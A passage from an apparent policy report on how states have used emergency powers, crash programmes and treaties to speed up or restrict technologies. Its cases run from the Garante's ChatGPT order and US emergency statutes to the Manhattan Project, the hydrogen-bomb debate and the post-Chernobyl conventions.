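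Italy could act alone partly because neither company had a recognized base in the European Union. Once a company has one, the regulator in the country where it is based normally takes the lead, and other national authorities can act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) applied this rule when it annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. By then, OpenAI had already changed the product in response to the quick order of 2023. No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

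Existing powers also limit which dangers a government can deal with quickly, because a regulator with a narrow remit will tend to act on the part of a problem that its law covers. The Garante could order changes to ChatGPT's handling of personal data within weeks, but it had no authority over whether the chatbot helped people write malicious software, for example.

### American emergency powers

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for emergencies that go beyond one regulator's field. The president declares an emergency, a term the act does not define, and names the laws he intends to use. He must publish the declaration and send it to Congress. A declaration activates well over 100 powers in other laws, though the act itself creates no substantive powers.

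An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and renewal is easy. Presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

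The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the US president one of the broadest emergency powers. He must first find an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and declare an emergency over it. He may then freeze foreign-owned assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act gives him little power over a dangerous product that Americans make and sell entirely at home. It also does not normally let him take ownership of frozen property, though he may confiscate some foreign property during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack.

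The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts informational materials and personal communications from the president's emergency powers. In August 2020 Trump used the act against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn, largely because of those exemptions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, about a year after Trump had begun using it to impose them.

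The Defense Production Act of 1950, which American officials have also threatened to use on AI and chip companies, does not require a declared emergency. It gives the president two main tools:

- **Priority orders.** The president, or an agency acting for him, finds that a contract is necessary or appropriate for national defense, a term that now also covers disaster preparedness and critical infrastructure. The company must then accept the order and fill it before its other work, and the act protects it from claims by customers who have to wait. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption.
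- **Funding.** The president may offer loans, grants or guaranteed purchases to expand production. He generally has to find that the product is essential to national defense and that industry would not supply it in time without help. In a declared emergency he can skip some of these requirements.

The US Defense Production Act no longer lets the president seize a factory, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The president also can't impose wage or price controls without congressional approval. Federal rules let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't normally supply, so the act works best when the needed industry already exists.

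On 27 March 2020 Trump told officials to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company delivered 30,000 in about five months, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer, so it is hard to say how much difference Trump's instruction made.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed in place but had to follow government instructions. One alternative was to seek a court order under a 1947 labour law delaying the strike for 80 days, but Truman disliked that law and the union had already postponed the strike for longer. He relied instead on his general constitutional authority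 as president and commander in chief.

The companies' lawyers went to a judge's house that night. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this order.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion became more influential. He described three levels of presidential power:

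1. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.
2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on circumstances.
3. The president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot limit.

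Jackson placed the steel seizure at the third level because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and settling strikes, and in 1947 had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. He also rejected the idea that a president gains extra powers simply because there is an emergency.

The ruling gives presidents a good reason to look for an existing law before acting, but the limits it sets are not firm. In 1981 the Court allowed the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although no law clearly authorized it, because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A court can also rule too late to matter. Germany's unlawful reactor shutdowns took effect before any judge ruled on them. Truman controlled the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Court ruled against him, but that ruling still had consequences, because the workers then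 went on strike for 53 days.

### Emergency powers in a parliamentary system

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to do far more than an American president could under the Defense Production Act. The British act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of energy supplies, transport and electronic communications. The monarch makes emergency regulations on the government's advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that the emergency is happening or about to happen, that new rules are urgently needed, and that existing laws are too slow or too weak.

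The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including allowing the state to take property without compensation. But they must be proportionate, and they cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act. They lapse seven days after being laid before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

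The British government did not use these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. It imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law. For much of the rest of its response, it relied on a new law, the Coronavirus Act, which took six days from introduction on 19 March 2020 to royal assent. A British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it can often get a new law almost as quickly as it could issue emergency regulations. An American president may face a Congress led by the other party, which makes existing statutes more valuable to the president.

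### Operation Warp Speed

A government that wants to speed up a technology needs someone to develop and make the product, so an order alone is not enough. On 15 May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defense departments to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to have 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna ran the logistics.

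Much of what the programme needed was already in place. BARDA, a federal agency created in 2006 to prepare for biological threats and pandemics, had paid companies to develop vaccines before, and it had begun funding coronavirus vaccines before the programme launched. Congress had provided emergency money in March. A 2004 law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize an unapproved vaccine in a declared emergency if it was reasonable to believe that the vaccine might work and that its known and potential benefits outweighed the risks. A 2005 law protected manufacturers from most injury lawsuits.

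The programme backed six main vaccine candidates that used three different technologies, so that one failure would not end the effort. It agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna, a young company with no approved product, received nearly $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer, which was working with the German company BioNTech, took no American money for development, but it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses. The government would pay only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses.

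Companies normally wait for good trial results before making a vaccine on a large scale. Operation Warp Speed paid several of them to prepare factories and produce doses while the trials were still running, and priority orders under the Defense Production Act moved them ahead of other customers for scarce materials. Suppose a final trial and the manufacturing build-up each take six months. Doing both at once takes six months instead of a year. If the vaccine has a 50% chance of failing and the early doses cost $1 billion, the expected waste is $500 million. Early production risks money but not safety, because nobody receives the doses until the trial is finished and regulators have reviewed it.

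The final trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines both began on 27 July and together enrolled more than 70,000 people. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, 210 days after the programme's launch, and Moderna's a week later. By late 2020 the usual estimate of the programme's cost was about $18 billion, up from the roughly $10 billion announced at the start.

The scientific work had started much earlier. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altering RNA could prevent a harmful immune reaction to it. Other researchers spent years developing tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells. After outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, scientists learned to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune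 system, and published the method in 2017.

Because of this work, Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days after Chinese researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed existed. The trials also finished quickly because they needed a set number of participants to fall ill, and COVID-19 was spreading widely.

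Warp Speed probably increased the number of doses more than it sped up the first authorization. Pfizer's vaccine was authorized first without federal development money, and Britain authorized it nine days before the United States, also using an existing emergency rule. The guaranteed order may still have encouraged Pfizer to expand production, and Moderna would have struggled to pay for a 30,000-person trial and large-scale manufacturing alone. Money did not speed up every candidate equally. Novavax received about $1.6 billion but had no American authorization until July 2022. HIV shows the limits of funding more clearly, since decades of well-funded research have not produced a licensed vaccine.

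Vaccination went badly at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose. State health departments, which had to run most of the campaign, had asked in October for at least $8.4 billion to prepare. They had received a few hundred million dollars when the first shots arrived on 14 December. On 27 December, Congress provided $8.75 billion for distribution.

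## How states have sped up a technology under threat

A *crash programme* is a state-directed effort that spends heavily and runs steps in parallel to get a technology sooner. The best known is the Manhattan Project, and officials planning Operation Warp Speed at first called their own effort MP2, for a second Manhattan Project. American leaders built an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Soviet leaders then built one because the Americans had, and the Soviet test helped persuade President Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

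### Two slow years

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei, so physicists soon saw that a runaway chain reaction might make a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*.

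Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, could not present the letter to him until 11 October. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project* that Roosevelt was noncommittal that day, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. A Uranium Committee of officials and officers first met on 21 October. It spent nothing until February 1940, and then only $6,000.

The scientists who wanted a bomb programme already feared Germany in 1939, but nobody knew whether a bomb was possible in time for the war. A bomb would need uranium-235, which makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so scientists could separate them only by their tiny difference in weight. A single laboratory spectrometer in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram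 of uranium-235.

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, an engineer in charge of the government's war research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Its reviewers supported more research but told him in May that an atomic bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. In a second review in July, the Academy promised no immediate applications.

British scientists were more encouraging. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had calculated that a bomb needed far less uranium-235 than most people assumed, and the government set up the MAUD Committee to check. The committee's report (MAUD Committee, 1941) concluded that 25 pounds would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Both estimates were far too optimistic, but Bush now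 had a method, a cost estimate and a target date. This was the ready proposal that Kingdon's theory requires, and it arrived almost two years after the alarm. James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but he changed his mind that September. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

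On 9 October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible but not to start production without further approval. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the programme's official historians regard this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. There is also a good case for dating the decision to June 1942, when Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale plants, since several countries had research programmes during the war but only the United States built the factories.

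### Parallel plants

The Army took over construction for the American atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. The Army's first manager hesitated to buy a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to secure the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials.

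Scientists were considering four ways to make the explosive:

- **Electromagnetic separation.** A magnet bends the path of the lighter uranium atoms more sharply, so they land in a different collector.
- **Gaseous diffusion.** Uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often.
- **Centrifuges.** Spinning the gas pushes the heavier molecules outwards.
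- **Plutonium.** A reactor turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract and that also works in a bomb.

In May 1942 the scientific leaders of the American atomic bomb project could not tell which of four methods of producing bomb material was best, so they recommended all four. That November General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his advisers dropped the centrifuge because its parts kept failing. They decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. On 1 December, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building facilities for plutonium production.

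Pursuing several routes at once raises the chance that at least one will work in time. If three routes each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, provided that their problems are unrelated. The real routes were less independent than this, since they competed for the same materials and engineers. No uranium process produced enough on its own, so by 1945 the Tennessee site was passing uranium through three of them in turn, including thermal diffusion, a method the Uranium Committee had dismissed in 1940. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium would start reacting too early in the simple gun-type bomb that suited uranium, so the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

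Skipping the pilot plants caused problems when the big plants started up. Gosling describes intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. The project cost about $2.2 billion through 1946, according to accounts from the official history. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, found that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or roughly one American in 250. Even so, the project accounted for less than 1% of the country's war spending.

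On 16 July 1945 the Army tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. It dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### The German bomb that never came close

Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before Groves was appointed. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that fission would not produce a weapon in time and handed the research back to civilians. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that June, and afterwards supported only modest work on a reactor. Gosling judges that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

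In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that he had no clear picture of German nuclear progress and still worried about being behind. British intelligence concluded around the start of 1944 that Germany had no large-scale programme, but Groves wanted firmer proof. He got it in November 1944, when Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear research, captured a physicist's papers in Strasbourg. In April 1945 the mission found a small reactor in a cave at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

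After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. Several refused at first to believe the news of Hiroshima. Historians still argue over whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics of a bomb or did not want to build one, but in either case Germany lacked the factories needed to make one.

Work on the American bomb continued partly because most of the money had already been spent. By the end of November 1944, the month of the Strasbourg discovery, the project had spent about 70% of what it would spend by the end of August 1945, according to monthly accounts from the official history reproduced in a reader's comment under Wellerstein's article. Stopping then would have saved relatively little, and the plants would have been built for nothing.

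The bomb had also gained other purposes. In September 1944, before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. In April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should win the war more quickly and save American lives, and that continued leadership in atomic weapons would make the country's future much safer. He did not cite Germany as a reason. The MAUD Committee had foreseen this change in 1941, when it wrote that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, "since no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

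Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had learned that Germany was not building a bomb. He appears to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. Most of his colleagues had no access to that intelligence, because Groves told people only what they needed for their own work.

### The Soviet reaction

Soviet leaders learned of the British and American work early. Spies in Britain passed on the MAUD findings in 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Joseph Stalin. Stalin approved a small research programme under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, whose laboratory still had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1944. The country was fighting a German invasion, and its leaders may have doubted that the spies were reliable and that the weapon would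 work.

The bombing of Hiroshima removed Soviet doubts about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee to run the atomic project. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, headed the committee and could draw on prison labour, foreign intelligence and almost any factory in the country. Kurchatov remained the scientific leader.

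The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, told Stalin that Beria did not understand the science and that the country should look for its own cheaper route instead of copying the Americans. Kapitsa left the committee at the end of 1945. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a large scale and not to look for cheap solutions.

Espionage made copying possible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist also at Los Alamos, independently supplied information about implosion. Kurchatov's team had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but it first built a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb because that design was known to work. The team tested its own design in 1951.

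Espionage could not supply uranium, and the Soviet Union had very little in 1945. The first large supply came from Germany, where a Soviet search team found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov later said this saved about a year in building a reactor. His team started a small experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946, and the first plutonium-producing reactor began running in the Urals in 1948. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the whole Soviet programme, a similar share of the population to the American programme.

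The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that espionage sped up the work, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it.

The first Soviet atomic test surprised officials in Washington more than it should have. York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. But many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it, and saw the Soviet Union as technologically backward. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told President Harry Truman that the bomb had come three years sooner than expected.

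### The case against the Super

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Some officials wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light ones. Physicists had worked on the theory since 1942 without much urgency. They hoped that an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and designers could always add more, so the bomb's explosive power had no obvious upper limit.

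Time's *A Matter of Energy* recounts that on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged an all-out effort. The commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, asked its scientific advisers whether to make one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the advisers. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, and all of them opposed a crash programme.

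The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the Super, a hydrogen bomb, within five years. But only exploding one could show whether a design worked, so exploring the idea meant building the bomb. The committee expected the weapon to devastate hundreds of square miles, which made it useful mainly for killing civilians. It argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

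Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex warning that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. They thought American work on it would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could set an example of limits on war by holding back. When a lawyer later asked Oppenheimer whether the annex opposed only a crash programme, he answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

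Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex that was harsher about the weapon but left American policy more open. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", because its destructive power had no limit. They wanted Truman to say publicly that developing it would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge did not require inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb before relying on it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that others could detect the test. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

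York stresses that the advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they recommended producing more atomic explosives, designing smaller weapons for the battlefield, and testing the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

The commissioners split three to two, with the majority advising Truman against building the weapon at that time (Lilienthal, 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought it would add little to American strength and would deepen the public's false belief that bombs were a cheap solution to military problems. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, suggested first approaching Moscow secretly about arms control, then building the bomb if that failed.

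### The case for it

In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He thought a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that a Soviet programme might already be well along. He also warned that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed course, Moscow could take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent.

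The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon "would be intolerable". They wanted to find out whether the bomb was feasible, since American defence planning depended on the answer, and they thought that having it might help deter war. They added that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it.

McMahon wrote the most detailed reply to the scientists. He argued that if the Super did no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and that if it did far more, existing bombs could not be an adequate answer to it. He calculated that destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or about 143 atomic bombs, and he saw no moral difference between the two methods. He estimated that development would cost $200–300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project had cost.

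McMahon's dilemma is weaker than it looks. A weapon can kill many more civilians without adding much to deterrence, because an enemy that expects to lose its major cities already has a strong reason not to attack. McMahon conceded that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. But the advisers were asking Truman to rely on this reasoning in a war for national survival, when an error could be fatal.

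Edward Teller, who had promoted the Super since the early 1940s, lobbied officials and recruited physicists. In an article published shortly after Truman's decision, he wrote that scientists should find out what was possible and that the public's representatives should decide whether to build or use it. This position helped the advocates, because scientists had to build and explode a device to find out what was possible.

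### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950 Lilienthal, the secretary of state and the defense secretary met Truman for about seven minutes. By most accounts Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice but to go ahead. Truman told the public in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would "continue" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

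The advocates won largely because both sides agreed on the question Truman cared about, which was whether the Soviets could build the Super. The commissioners had agreed unanimously that the Soviets could probably develop it in about the time the Americans would need, so the opponents had to convince Truman either that the Soviets would hold back or that coming second would not matter. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

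The advocates also had more powerful allies, in Congress and the Defense Department, while Lilienthal was about to leave office. Secrecy hurt the opponents more than the advocates. The public knew that a terrifying weapon might exist, because a senator had mentioned the superbomb on television in November and newspapers had taken up the story. But the advisers' report remained secret until 1974. On the day of the decision, Truman wrote to Lilienthal ordering that officials release nothing further without presidential approval.

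Finally, the step looked small because Truman officially asked the commission only to determine whether the weapon was feasible. The document behind his decision, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the possibility that such a programme would prejudge the larger decisions, and it soon did. Fuchs, who had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, was arrested in Britain on 2 February. On 10 March, Truman approved preparations for production, although nobody yet had a workable design.

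In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. New calculations had made Edward Teller's original design look hopeless. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small atomic explosion could set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released energy equal to 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

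The Soviets tested a weaker bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true superbomb in November 1955. York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, used these dates to test the advisers' advice. He imagined that the United States had held back and the Soviets had tested their bombs on the same dates. The 1953 test would then have alarmed the Americans into starting a crash programme, and they would have tested their own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, about when the Soviets tested theirs. The Americans would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, and both sides would have needed years to build superbombs in quantity. York concludes that waiting would almost surely not have led to disaster.

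His argument depends on the Americans finding the Teller–Ulam design as quickly in 1955 as they did in 1951, which nobody can know. Its strength is that it does not require Soviet goodwill. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. Sakharov's account is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviets would have followed an American example, but much weaker evidence against the view that the United States could safely have waited.

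### Urgency and feasibility

| Programme | Warning | Go-ahead | First test | Days to go-ahead | Days from go-ahead to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Sachs briefs Roosevelt, 11 October 1939 | 9 October 1941 | 16 July 1945 | 729 | 1,376 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 20 August 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 14 | 1,470 |
| American hydrogen bomb | Truman announces Soviet test, 23 September 1949 | 31 January 1950 | 1 November 1952 | 130 | 1,005 |

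In each case leaders believed that a rival had the weapon or might soon get it. American leaders were wrong about Germany, Soviet leaders were right about the United States in 1945, and American leaders were partly right in 1949 about the Soviet Union, which was working on fusion but was not close to a superbomb. Secrecy made the errors hard to correct. Only a handful of Americans could check the German threat against the evidence, and in 1949 nobody in Washington could check Strauss's guess that the Soviets had already made considerable progress.

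How quickly leaders decided depended mostly on whether they believed the weapon would work. Roosevelt heard the warning about Germany in 1939 but committed only after the British produced a plausible design. Stalin had years of spy reports but acted on a large scale only after seeing that a bomb worked. He then did so within two weeks, although the end of the war in Europe had also freed resources. The hydrogen bomb is a partial exception, since Truman went ahead without a workable design, but even the project's opponents had told him it had a better than even chance of success.

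Once a state had decided to go ahead, money sped up the work where the problem was industrial scale. The Americans built several plants at once and accepted that some would fail. The Soviets had the design of a working bomb but still took slightly longer than the Americans, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. Money helped less with the hydrogen bomb until Teller and Ulam had their idea for its design. Funding could not guarantee that idea, but the crash programme may have led them to it sooner, since they found it during the final calculations for a fusion experiment planned in response to the Soviet test.

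Urgency was not enough to make Germany pursue an atomic bomb at full scale. In 1942 it was fighting a world war and had some of the best nuclear physicists, but its officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In June of that year, the same month that armaments minister Albert Speer met the physicist Werner Heisenberg, Roosevelt approved the plan for American plants to produce the material for a bomb.

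## How states have restricted a technology under threat

A government can start a crash programme on its own, but a restriction often fails unless rivals, companies or scientists cooperate. States have still agreed on some restrictions within months. The table gives times in days from the event that caused each alarm.

| Trigger | Response | Days | Ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reveals Dolly, a cloned sheep, 23 February 1997 | President Clinton bars federal money for human cloning, 4 March 1997 | 9 | Presidential control of agencies, limits on funding embryo research |
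| Chernobyl reactor explodes, 26 April 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents, 26 September 1986 | 153 | International agency, written guidelines |
| Cuban missile crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | 235 | Earlier proposals for faster communication |
| Cuban missile crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 281 | Draft treaty, four years of talks |
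| Scientists warn about recombinant DNA, 26 July 1974 | American research guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 698 | Federal funding of much of the research |
| Researchers report the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 853 | Framework treaty without limits |
| Three Mile Island accident, 28 March 1979 | No treaty | – | International agency, voluntary standards |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Baruch Plan fails | – | Newly founded United Nations |

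How quickly states acted had little to do with how much harm the event had done. Dolly the cloned sheep hurt nobody, yet the American president acted in nine days. The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, and the plan to control atomic weapons failed. Counting from the triggering event also makes some responses look faster than they were. Scientists had warned about the ozone layer almost 11 years before anyone reported a hole in it, and governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s.

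### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Foreign governments asked for information and reviewed their own plants but signed no treaty.

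After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bring governments together to draft a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), members saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time, so they decided to write advisory guidelines first. The IAEA published its *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* in 1984, almost five years after the accident. A second set, on reporting accidents to other countries, followed in 1985.

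On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. The delay left other countries less time to protect people and food, and their lawyers struggled to find any rule that had required the Soviet Union to warn them.

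The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the official timeline. The agency's board decided on 21 May to convene government experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on two treaties by 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. The treaty on notification took effect a month later because only three states had to accept it.

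The experts needed less than four weeks largely because the IAEA's staff had turned the guidelines written after Three Mile Island into working drafts. The members who had put off a treaty in the early 1980s had not intended the guidelines as preparation for one.

The comparison between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl does not by itself show that harm has to cross a border before states will sign a treaty, although it is often used as evidence of this. Chernobyl was also far more destructive, and the guidelines did not yet exist in 1979. If Chernobyl had happened first, the same treaties might have taken much longer.

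The treaties required little of states. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) obliges a state to report an accident at once if the radiation could affect safety in another country, and then to share what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. It sets no limits on how countries design or run reactors. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

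Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law, points out in his chapter for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that the convention lets the country where an accident happens decide whether the radiation matters to other countries. The Soviet Union had maintained that Chernobyl released nothing harmful to other states. Pelzer concludes that it would probably have kept silent even if the convention had been in force, and could have done so legally. The second treaty, on assistance, also lets each state decide whether to help, although a draft would have required states to use their "best endeavours" to do so.

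Pelzer still thinks the treaties were an improvement, because states previously had only vague customs to rely on. He doubts that 62 governments could have agreed on anything stricter during the Cold War, and notes that many countries later signed more precise agreements with their neighbours.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. The chemical industry fought further limits, and worldwide use soon grew again.

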